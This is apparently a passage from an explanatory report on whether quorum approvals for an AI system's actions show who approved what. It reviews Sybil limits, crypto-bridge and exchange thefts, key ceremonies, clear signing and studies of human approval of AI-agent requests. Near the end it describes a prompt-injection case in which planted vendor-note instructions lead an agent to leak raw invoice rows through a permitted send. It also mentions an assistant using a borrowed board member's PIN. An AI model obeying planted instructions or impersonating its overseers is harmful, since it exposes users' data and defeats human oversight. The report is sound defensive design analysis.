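These proofs would help a board less than they help an election. In an election, Mallory needs to be sure that Alice cannot vote any other way. Someone who wants the archive erased needs only three contributions to a signature, and doesn't care whether the members could also have signed something else. A member who has complete knowledge of her share can give the attacker a copy. Kelkar and colleagues expect voters to refuse such deals when the voting key also controls their money, but a board member's share doesn't control her money. They also point out that the proof shows only that some entity has the whole key. If the mining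 chip is in someone else's office, that entity may not be the member.

Proofs of complete knowledge also conflict with attestation. W3C expects an authenticator never to expose its private key to anyone, "not even to the owner of the authenticator". A proof of complete knowledge requires that the holder could have copied the key, so a board has to choose, for each key, between this proof and hardware that prevents copying. Theft is the more likely problem for most boards, so the hardware seems the better choice.

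Kelkar and colleagues describe another use of proofs of complete knowledge, called key-coupling, that bears on claim 4. A proof for two keys joined together shows that one entity has both, so an honest owner can prove that two accounts are hers. A board needs proof of the opposite, that nobody has two of its shares, and someone who secretly holds two will decline to couple them.

### Why a network cannot count people by itself

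*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are distinct when no trusted authority vouches for them. In the paper, an entity is a real participant, and an identity is the name or key that the participant presents. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities. An entity can easily create another key, so unforgeable signatures don't help show that two keys belong to different entities.

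Without an authority, the computer can test newcomers directly. Two entities can prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one entity needs for one. Douceur proves two limits on this:

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. Someone with a hundred times the computing power of an old laptop can pose as a hundred old laptops.
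2. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, one attacker can present any number of identities, because the same resources are free again for the next test.

The alternative is to accept anyone for whom q existing identities vouch, which has two limits of its own:

3. A group of q colluding attackers can admit any number of fakes. A smaller group can do so too if it has enough computing power to pose as q identities in the first place.
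4. Even one weak attacker can gain several identities if the honest participants carry out their checks at different times. With 20 honest participants and q = 4, the attacker splits them into five groups of four, presents a different identity to each group and ends up with five.

Proving that identities are distinct without an authority requires participants with nearly equal resources, testing everyone at the same time, and having more participants vouch for an identity than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

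A company board is small and its members know each other, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from knowing who they are, but it does show where that knowledge has to come from. People in a room can easily meet Douceur's conditions. Everyone has exactly one body, so ρ is 1, and five people sitting at a table together have passed a test that one person could not. They have to be there at the same time. If an administrator enrols the members by video call on five different days, one impostor with five disguises could take all five shares.

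The other route is to rely on a trusted authority. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes, the authority must ensure that each entity receives exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for doing this. Douceur also warns that apparently unrelated changes to a system can undermine an authority the system implicitly relies on.

### Ronin and Multichain

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between the Ethereum blockchain and Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity. Nine servers called validators each had a key, and any five together could release funds. On 23 March 2022 an attacker released 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, in two transactions. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) confirms that the signatures matched five validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of them, and a separate organization, Axie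 DAO, ran the fifth.

According to Ronin's later postmortem, *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker got in through one of many Sky Mavis employees targeted with phishing messages, and gained access to the company's systems and its four validators. The fifth signature was Axie DAO's. In November 2021, during a surge of users, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. This arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attacker could obtain Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server.

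Both accounts are inconsistent about that fifth validator. Each states in one place that the attacker had five private keys, and in another that the attacker got that validator's signature through the server. If the second version is right, Axie DAO never lost its key, and protecting the key better would have made no difference.

Sky Mavis was supposed to need one more signature to reach the threshold. The forgotten permission let it reach the threshold alone, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could too. The company raised the threshold to eight, which would have left this attacker three signatures short. It also blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than 100 in the long term. More validators help only if an intruder in one company's systems can't reach them, and the number of keys doesn't show whether that is true.

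Claim 3 also failed in this theft. The old bridge could release sums of this size without human involvement, and Sky Mavis promised to change this in the redesign. Nobody at the company noticed the missing money for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Multichain, another bridge, spread its key shares over several servers, or nodes. According to a July 2023 statement by its team, reproduced in Binance (2023), all the nodes ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, Zhaojun, and nobody else on the team could log in to it. The team wrote that Chinese police had taken Zhaojun away on 21 May, and that when it contacted the node operators, it learned that their access no longer worked. In June his family got into the account from his home computer. On 7 July someone moved users' assets to unknown addresses, and two days later his sister moved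 what remained, saying that she wanted to preserve it.

Multichain had several nodes and several operators, but whoever controlled one cloud account controlled all the nodes. The mathematics may have worked perfectly, but its security proof assumes that an attacker corrupts fewer than m key holders, and a single login to that account was enough to corrupt at least m.

The team had reasons to blame an absent colleague, and nobody has independently confirmed its whole account. But it also admitted a serious fault in its own product, which makes the part about the cloud account more believable. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), Fantom, a customer, argued before the Singapore High Court that Multichain's terms had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", and it won about US$2.19 million. Multichain did not take part, so the judge mostly relied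 on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding on whether it was true. The judgment puts the assets moved on 7 July at over US$127 million.

Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that Zhaojun and his sister were responsible for withdrawing over $130 million, but in its statement the team attributed only the 9 July transfer to the sister. For 7 July, the team passed on her report of a login from an address in Kunming and didn't name anyone.

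### Making sure that the members are different people

The most direct remedy is to enrol everyone in person and at the same time. The five board members meet, check each other's identity, and generate the key jointly on their own attested devices. If the administrator never handles a share or a device, this also prevents the administrator from enrolling three invented members. The meeting gives the board good evidence that five different people hold the five shares, but no evidence about who will use the devices later. Expiry dates help because nobody has to remember to cancel a permission. Axie DAO's permission would have been harmless by March 2022 if it had been set to expire at the end of December, as a mandate in Ganesan's design can be.

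Some quorums consist of people who will never meet, or who want to remain anonymous. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that could serve them. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one, which they could use to show a website that they are a real human without revealing which one. Each person would have the same pseudonym on every visit to a given site, so a gate could check that three approvals came from three credentials without learning any names.

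The issuer here serves as Douceur's trusted authority, and the count is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. A gate that accepts credentials from two issuers may count one person twice. A credential also does not show who is using it at the moment of signing, since its owner can lend it, sell it or leave it on a computer that an AI agent controls. Personhood credentials were still a separate proposal from the signing tools in November 2026. Ganesan says they address a complementary problem, proving that a human is present, and does not build them into the Agent Authenticator.

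Blockchain projects often look instead at whom the keyholders work for. Many give emergency powers to a multisig group called a security council and require some of its members to come from outside the company that built the network. To guarantee that at least one outsider signs every action, insiders must hold at most m − 1 keys, so outsiders need at least n − m + 1. A council of eight with a threshold of six needs at least three outsiders.

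Ronin's validators would have passed this test. With nine keys and a threshold of five, the formula requires five outsiders, and exactly five validators were outside Sky Mavis. But the rule covers only who is supposed to hold the keys when someone checks. To learn more, a project would have to ask who hosts each outsider's signing machine, who can reset its password and who else has permission to use it. Multichain would have failed on the first question. Even good answers would show only that the outsiders control their keys separately, and people who do so may still think alike.

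### Signing in front of witnesses

All these checks happen before any signing. In a witnessed key ceremony, by contrast, people watch the key being used. The best-known example protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Signatures protect the system's answers from tampering, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key, which the non-profit organization ICANN manages. The root key produces ordinary signatures rather than threshold signatures, but it is kept in secure hardware, and unlocking it has traditionally required at least three of a facility's seven designated outsiders.

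ICANN's *Inside the Room* describes these outsiders, the Trusted Community Representatives, as independent security experts from around the world. Ceremonies typically take place four times a year. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), staff from ICANN and Verisign, the company whose keys the ceremony signs, attend along with external auditors and occasional guests. Verisign prepares the file for signing a month or two in advance. The public can watch the ceremonies too. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the official page for the ceremony in California on 12 August 2026, has the recorded broadcast, the audit footage and the agenda. At that ceremony, staff also destroyed two old hardware modules in front of the same witnesses.

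This is strong evidence for claims 3 and 4 at the time of signing. To fake it, someone would have to deceive or recruit the representatives, staff and auditors together, on camera. The evidence comes from the people in the room and the recordings, because the signature would also verify if one person had made it alone.

The procedure has improved through use. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant's account, describes a plastic shield that ICANN added so that nobody could inspect a memory card's contacts by eye. It also describes a failed safe lock that delayed one ceremony by two days. A larger worry is that both facilities are in the United States. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) covers a ceremony held at the Virginia facility. Although the representatives come from many countries, one government could keep them all out.

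The witnesses also see only the first step of each ceremony's delegation, in which the root key signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next calendar quarter. Verisign then signs the root data with those keys without the representatives in the room. As with an agent acting under a mandate, several people demonstrably approved the delegation, but none of them approved the individual uses that followed.

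A gate on an AI system could not require signers to meet in person for routine requests, which may arrive every few minutes. But erasing the only copy of an archive is rare and seldom urgent, so a company could require three board members to sign that exact request in one room with an auditor. An assistant who had borrowed a board member's PIN would then have to sign in front of the others, who would see that the assistant was not the board member.

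## Whether the signers saw the action they signed

Three board members can sit in one room with an auditor and still sign the wrong request. They approve words that software generates from the data and shows on a screen, while their keys sign the data itself. Claim 5, that each member saw the action that the signature released, fails if the words don't match the data or if the data later have an effect that the words didn't describe.

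### From an intention to an effect

Suppose the company has two copies of its archive, A and B, and the board wants to erase B. The action takes five forms between the members' minds and the storage system:

| Form | In the example | What can go wrong at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | The board wants copy B gone | |
| Request | A file with an erase command and the name of a copy | Whoever drafts it, perhaps an AI system, names copy A |
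| Displayed text | "Erase archive copy B" | The software displays text that doesn't match the request |
| Signed bytes | The exact data that the member's key signs | The software displays one request and sends the key another |
| Executed effect | Copy B disappears | Copy A has failed in the meantime, so B was the only copy left |

Engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the text shown to a signer match the bytes the key signs. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) names this as the goal for Ethereum, where users approve transactions that can move everything they own. First, the text must come from the same bytes that the key is about to sign. Second, two requests must never produce the same text if their effects differ in a way the signer would care about. A device that always displays "Approve this request?" fails the second condition even if nobody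 has tampered with it.

Blind signing means approving a message whose real content the signer cannot read or does not check. It is unrelated to "blind signatures", a cryptographic technique for privacy. According to Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, blind signing has been a problem for Ethereum from the start, and an attacker who compromises any step on the way to the signer can insert a harmful request.

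A hardware key that shows only a hash doesn't let a board member see what she is signing, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to learn what the request does. She can hash the readable request on a second computer and compare the two results. This helps, but she is now relying on the second computer to show her what she is signing.

She also has to compare the whole hash, which is usually 64 characters long. If she checks only the first four and last four characters, an attacker can change a meaningless reference number in a harmful request until its hash matches in those eight places. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which an ordinary graphics card can make in under a minute.

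### Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a multisig that needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025, the signers set out to make a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. They used Safe{Wallet}, another company's web interface, which shows each signer the pending transaction and collects the signatures. But the transaction they signed gave attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers soon took about $1.5 billion. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the FBI confirmed the thieves belonged to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

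The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost $6.3 billion (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*). Binance's own systems signed the attacker's transactions, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), and exchanges let wallets of that kind pay out without a person's approval. Bybit is more useful here because people looked at a screen and approved something.

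The signatures themselves were in order. Curvegrid (2025) describes them as valid signatures from three of six signers, "presumably all ByBit staff members".

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the altered code in the web page. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer on the page, the code sent a different transaction to the signing device, then restored the original transaction after the device had signed. Rivas and colleagues conclude that every signer saw the intended transfer on the web page. They had to infer this because Safe's servers no longer provide the stored records for Bybit's wallet.

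The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported interim findings from the security firm Sygnia, which Bybit released five days after the theft. Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage, which the attackers seem to have reached through a Safe developer's computer. It found the altered code in the browsers of all the machines used to start and sign the transaction, but no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's infrastructure. These findings corrected early reports that the attackers had infected the signers' devices. A malware scan of the signers' laptops that morning would probably have found little, because the code arrived as part of a web page the signers had good reason to trust.

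Other Safe customers had little chance of noticing either. The code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which Sygnia thought probably belonged to the attackers. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers replaced it with a clean version.

A quorum gives some protection against a false display. All three signatures must cover the same bytes, so if only one signer's screen is false, her device signs a different transaction from the others and the quorum isn't met. The attackers had to deceive all three signers in the same way. They could do this because all three used the same web page, so having three signers check the transaction gave little more protection than having one.

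### What the signing devices showed

Each signer still had a display that the altered web page didn't control, the screen of the hardware wallet holding their key. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's former chief executive, asked at the time how the attackers had got past this screen for several signers. An analyst from Chainalysis, a firm that helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their devices.

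That is probably true, but it may be a little unfair to the signers. Rivas and colleagues didn't know exactly which devices Bybit had used, so they reproduced the two transactions on test devices. Some hardware wallets could show the separate fields of the request, and others offered only blind signing. Even when the fields were shown, they were mostly long strings of characters that few people could interpret. The most important difference was in one field, which had changed from 0 to 1. With 0, the wallet holding the money makes an ordinary call, such as a payment, but with 1 it runs another program's code with its own authority, and that code can replace the rules that protect the money.

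A specialist might have stopped at that 1. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting on 14 January, so even a signer who noticed it could have found an innocent explanation. If the devices did show the fields, the signers technically had the truth in front of them, in a form almost nobody could use. (A signer who reads a plain description of a harmful action and approves it anyway has made a different mistake.)

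A signature should be bound to the exact effect of a transaction, but Bybit's signatures were bound only to exact bytes. The signers had no plain explanation, derived from those bytes, that they were about to hand control of the wallet to someone else's program.

Rivas and colleagues partly blame the wallet's flexibility. Bybit needed only two kinds of transfer, but the wallet could run almost any program. A wallet limited to those transfers could have described each one in readable words, and it could not have carried out the attackers' request. The board could likewise limit its gate to a short list of actions, each described by a fixed sentence such as "Erase copy [name] of archive [name]". This seems to be the most dependable remedy, because an action that isn't on the list can't be disguised as one that is. However, the board would have to go through a slower procedure whenever it needed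 an action that isn't on the list.

The wallet itself has to enforce any policy on which transactions are allowed. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against a policy might have prevented the Bybit theft. But the attackers collected the signatures and submitted the transaction themselves, which the wallet allowed anyone to do, so they could have bypassed any service the wallet didn't require. Bybit already had an AI system that inspected suspicious withdrawals, but according to Communications of the ACM, it probably didn't cover Safe's developer machines or interface updates.

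### Drift

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its most powerful settings, and any two members could approve a change. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two members' approvals to make themselves the administrator. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), they then had the platform accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, loosened withdrawal limits and took about $285 million in roughly twelve minutes.

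The members had signed beforehand. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, as Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains, so a member who signs by mistake is usually safe within minutes. A feature called a durable nonce removes this limit for people who need to sign offline or submit a transaction later. This nonce is a stored marker included in the transaction, not the secret number used to make a Schnorr signature. The transaction stays valid until someone uses it or whoever controls the marker changes the marker, so a member who has second thoughts cannot simply withdraw her signature.

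BlockSec reconstructed the sequence from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

1. On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared, two linked to council members and two under the attackers' control. BlockSec takes this to mean that two members had already signed.
2. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new multisig, which made those approvals useless.
3. By 30 March, another such account had appeared, linked to a member of the new council. BlockSec infers that the attackers had again obtained two approvals.
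4. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attackers submitted the transactions. Drift had set no delay between approval and execution, so the change of administrator took effect at once.

It is well established that the attackers had two valid approvals and chose when to use them. *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul*, which covers Drift's June statement, reports that the theft involved no flaw in the platform's contracts and no compromised seed phrases, the master secrets behind a wallet's keys. Drift's statement attributes the approvals to social engineering, meaning that the attackers manipulated people.

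How they did so is less clear. On the day, Drift announced only a "novel attack involving durable nonces" (quoted in Garcia, 2026). Two days later, BlockSec wrote of phishing or misleading signing requests, but blockchain records can't show what was on a member's screen.

Drift's full account later in April, summarized in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, described people who posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences over six months, and deposited $1 million of their own money. One contributor may have picked up malicious code by copying the firm's software, and the firm urged another to install a test app that may have been malicious. Drift offered these as possibilities, but Crowell & Moring's summary presents the malicious code as fact.

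Drift also said that it had removed "the compromised wallets" from the multisig. That could mean several things:

- If malware controlled the members' computers, they may have seen a false request, as at Bybit, and claim 5 failed.
- If the malware could use their keys unaided, they may have seen nothing at all, and claim 3 failed.
- If their computers were clean, they may have seen the real request along with a false explanation of it, so that claim 6, about understanding, failed.

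The signatures would look the same in each case.

The later failure doesn't depend on which of these is right. The members approved something at one time, and it took effect when someone else chose. So an approval also has to be bound to a time. This matters even when everyone is honest. If the board signs a request on Monday to erase copy B, and copy A fails on Wednesday, carrying out the request on Thursday will destroy the last copy, even though everything the members read was accurate on Monday.

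### Linking a payment to its amount and payee

Since September 2019, European payment law has required a limited binding between a payer's authorization and the payment's effect, which banks call dynamic linking. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers remote electronic payments, such as online bank transfers. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, so that a change to either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

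It works well for payments because amount and payee describe nearly everything that matters about them. The substituted Bybit transaction was more complicated, and its amount was zero. A signer who had seen "0 ether, unknown recipient" in plain text might have stopped, but only because she was expecting a large transfer to a familiar wallet. Neither field described the handover of control. For an erasure, the equivalent fields would have to include which copy is being erased, whether other copies exist and whether anyone can undo the erasure.

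The rule has a small gap even for payments. When a payer approves a batch, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees. If a batch pays €10,000 to one supplier and €100 to another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the list. A board that approves several actions together should therefore bind its signature to each action separately.

Dynamic linking still depends on the bank's software and the payer's phone to display the right details. The regulation allows one phone to both start and approve a payment, as long as the bank takes steps to limit the damage from tampering. Dynamic linking also depends on the payer recognizing the payee. Payers usually can't recognize a payee by account number, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the number.

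### Readable signing

Ethereum's developers face a harder problem than the banks, because an Ethereum transaction can call any program. Under the draft standard *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a program's developers publish a file that wallets use to describe its transactions. The file lists the program's addresses, labels each function with a plain purpose such as "Send", and specifies how to format each field. Before using the file, the wallet must check that the transaction is for one of those addresses. It then decodes the transaction's bytes and formats the values. For example, if a token has six decimal places, the wallet shows a raw value of 1,500,000 as 1.5 tokens.

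ERC-7730's address check would have helped at Bybit. The attackers' program imitated the format of a token transfer, and a decoder that checked only the format might have displayed it as one. With the address check, a real token's file does not apply to a program at a different address.

But the harmful instruction at Bybit was nested inside a larger request. When a wallet finds no description for a nested instruction, the draft lets it display a hash, so the signer still can't see what the instruction does. Castillo and colleagues also expect hardware wallets to handle nested instructions only with restrictions at first. The standard would have protected Bybit if its devices had refused to sign anything they couldn't describe. If they had only shown a warning, the result would have depended on how the signers reacted.

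Someone also has to check that the descriptions are true. Bruikman explains that anyone can contribute one, that independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and that wallet makers decide which reviewers to trust. Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers will try to plant misleading descriptions. Names are another weak point, because wallets look them up elsewhere. A worthless token can have the same name as USDT, a widely used dollar token. And if a token's name contains "to vitalik.eth", a sentence that includes the name may make it look as if the money is going to that person.

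Bartosz Rozwarski and Alex Forshtat, who co-wrote the draft, disagree about what should happen once reviewers withdraw their support for a description. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, Rozwarski argues that the wallet would find no valid endorsement and refuse to show a readable version. Forshtat wants a separate status for descriptions that reviewers removed as malicious. His proposal seems better for signers. Missing descriptions are common and usually harmless, so signers who often see a message about them will probably learn to ignore it.

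Readable signing thus replaces trust in one website with trust in the people who write and review the descriptions, and in the device that applies them. This is an improvement because anyone can examine a published description months before it matters, whereas Safe's altered code ran only for its target. A board with a short list of actions could itself approve each description when it sets up the gate. It could also include a hash of the description in every signed request, so that an investigator could later determine what each member's device should have displayed.

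### A second screen

Rivas and colleagues think a hardware wallet with a readable display can protect a signer even when an attacker fully controls her laptop. If a board doesn't want to rely on one company's display, it can give each member a second display from another supplier.

The second screen has to decode the bytes that the key is about to sign, so the best place for it is on the device that holds the key. At Bybit, the altered code sent Safe's server the original, harmless transaction along with a signature on the harmful one. Even a phone from a different supplier would have shown the harmless transaction if it had fetched its data from that server.

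The server could have caught the mismatch, because the signature was not valid for the transaction submitted with it. Safe has since added this check, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects such a request. FROST allows a similar check. If a member's laptop swaps the request, her signature share will fail the Coordinator's test. This test does not protect against a dishonest Coordinator, who could send the same harmful request to everyone.

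A second screen helps only if the two suppliers are separate in practice. Two wallets that take their descriptions from the same registry will show the same false description if the registry is wrong. It also helps only if the member compares the screens every time, even after they have matched many times.

### Expiry, single use and a delay

The board can bind an approval to a time by putting an expiry time inside the signed request and having the gate refuse the request after that. Choosing the period is difficult. The Drift approvals dated from after the council's move on 27 March and were less than six days old when the attackers used them, so a one-week expiry would have made no difference. A one-hour expiry might have stopped the theft, because the attackers would have had to obtain and use both approvals within the hour. But a board spread over several time zones may need a day to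 collect three honest signatures.

Expiry would not have protected Bybit, because the attackers used the signatures immediately. It also depends on the gate's clock, so anyone who can turn the clock back can make an expired approval valid again.

The gate can protect the archive better by checking the state of the archive as well as the time. The request to erase copy B could include the condition "only if copy A exists and is intact", which the gate would test just before acting. Copy A's failure on Wednesday would then stop the erasure on Thursday. This works only for conditions that the board thought of and that the gate can measure reliably.

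Single use means the gate gives each request a number and never accepts the same number twice. Without this, anyone who kept a copy of a valid approval could run the action again. This protection depends on the gate's record of used numbers, so restoring the gate from an old backup could make used approvals valid again. Neither theft involved a repeated approval. A durable nonce already works only once, but the Drift attackers needed only one use.

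When Drift changed its council, moving to a new multisig cancelled every approval collected under the old one and forced the attackers to start again. A gate could get the same benefit by letting any member cancel all pending approvals at once. But a member would do this only if she suspected something, and the Drift members apparently didn't.

A mandatory delay handles that problem better because it gives other people a chance to notice. The gate publishes each approved request, waits a day or two, and acts only if nobody with veto power objects. BlockSec considers such delays critical for high-privilege actions. At Drift, a delay would have made public a change of administrator that nobody at the company had planned, which is much harder to overlook than four nonce accounts and a few signatures.

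A delay would have made the Bybit theft harder too. The attackers needed to deceive three signers only until they signed. With a two-day wait, they would also have had to deceive everyone who examined the pending transaction, including people who didn't use Safe's web page.

The veto holders must receive an accurate description from a source the attacker doesn't control, and someone must be on duty to read it. The delay must also apply to changes to the gate. Otherwise, an attacker can use one stolen approval to switch off the delay, much as the Drift attackers loosened the withdrawal limits before taking the money.

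A veto lets one stubborn or compromised holder block legitimate work, and some emergencies can't wait two days. The company could let emergency actions skip the delay if they only make things safer, such as pausing the AI system, but keep it for actions such as erasing an archive, which can almost always wait.

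## Whether the signers understood the action and gave it thought

Claim 6, that each board member understood the action, can be false even if every member's device shows "Erase archive copy B", her key signs exactly that, and the gate erases exactly that copy. She may have tapped "approve" without reading, or read the words without realizing what the company would lose. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from several experiments, published in 2026, on people who approve or refuse requests from AI agents.

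### What one approval is worth

An approval is evidence that a request is sound only if the signer is less likely to approve a harmful one. The likelihood ratio of her approval measures how much less likely:

likelihood ratio = (share of sound requests she approves) ÷ (share of harmful requests she approves)

If a signer approves 90% of sound requests and 30% of harmful ones, she is three times as likely to approve a sound request as a harmful one. If she approves everything, that ratio is 1, and her approval gives no information about whether a request is sound.

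The ratio determines how much an approval should change confidence that a request is sound. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is sound after she approves it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Suppose one request in ten is harmful, so the odds are 9 to 1 that a request is sound. An approval with a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 27 to 1, and the chance of harm falls from 10% to about 3.6%.

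The ratio depends mostly on the share of harmful requests the signer approves. If she approves a quarter of them, her ratio can't exceed 4, even if she approves every sound request. To reach 20, she has to refuse at least 95% of the harmful ones. But a signer can also get a high ratio by refusing nearly everything. Someone who approves 2% of sound requests and 0.1% of harmful ones has a ratio of 20, but a board of such people would approve almost nothing. Anyone reporting the ratio therefore also has to report the share of sound requests approved.

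### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose programming tool Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The dangerous command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%) and approved by the other 910.

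These testers' likelihood ratio was at most 100 ÷ 86.4, or 1.16, which assumes they approved every sound command. At that ratio, if one request in ten is harmful, an approval from one of them would lower the chance of harm from 10% to 8.8%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Security researchers call this approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests, nearly all of them harmless, start to approve without looking. Some of the drop could have another cause, since testers who clicked quickly would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't explain all the misses, and fewer prompts alone would not have made these testers good at spotting danger.

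The testers had little to lose from a bad command because they were not working on their own projects, and a developer protecting her own files might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an AI classifier would review commands in place of the user by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But a bias would have to be enormous to turn a good catch rate into 13.6%. The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

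In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If exactly 3% were harmful and users refused only those, 97% would be the correct approval rate. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when asked about a whole piece of work. However, a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that she would spot a dangerous one.

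### What signers see and how well they choose

The testers saw a bare command. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people decide better with more to go on. They had 80 volunteers review requests from an AI agent that was handling email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on sound requests and six on harmful ones, which gave 960 decisions in all. Each used one of four interfaces:

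- The first showed a short description of the action.
- The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, in order of time.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it picked out the earlier steps that mattered and stated their combined consequence in one place.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a similar test with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

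| Study and what people saw | Sound requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts | at most 100% | 86.4% | at most 1.16 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |
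| Yan, approval of each action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement in the study by Hossain and colleagues came from giving people more facts. Whether organizing the facts around the consequence also helped is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth interface had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The extra information also took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the stated consequence.

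Even the best of these ratios is modest. If one request in ten is harmful, an approval with a ratio of 3.6 leaves a 3% chance that the request is harmful. The conditions were favourable in some ways, since half of the requests were harmful and the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. But the volunteers were unpaid, and professionals might do better.

The studies also count different things as harmful, so small differences between their ratios mean little. In Yan's study, "harmful" meant only that nobody had asked for the action. One of the seven harmful actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed, perhaps because they were glad of it. The group approved 32% of the other six, and excluding the call raises its ratio to about 2.9.

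A board would have the same difficulty measuring its own members. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas with different attitudes to risk label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People might agree more or less, but a board has to decide which requests count as harmful before it can measure how many its members catch.

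Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions referred to them. This figure isn't fairly comparable with the 40.3% in the other group, because the "never" rules had already removed some actions. Even with those counted as blocked, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead, and the participants felt no less in control than the people who had decided on each action individually. A company rule to "always ask the board" similarly leaves every decision until the day, so it protects the archive only if the board decides well then.

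### When no single request is harmful

Some harmful results can't be seen in any single request, however clearly the screen describes it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, someone asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

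A board can make the same mistake over several weeks. In March, three of its five members approve copying staff medical records into a folder for the company's analysts. In April, three members approve giving an outside consultant access to that folder. Each request is accurate and sounds reasonable, but together they give the consultant access to the medical records. The two groups of three must share at least one member, but they may share only one. In that case, the other four members have each seen only one of the requests, and the member who saw both may not remember the first when approving the second.

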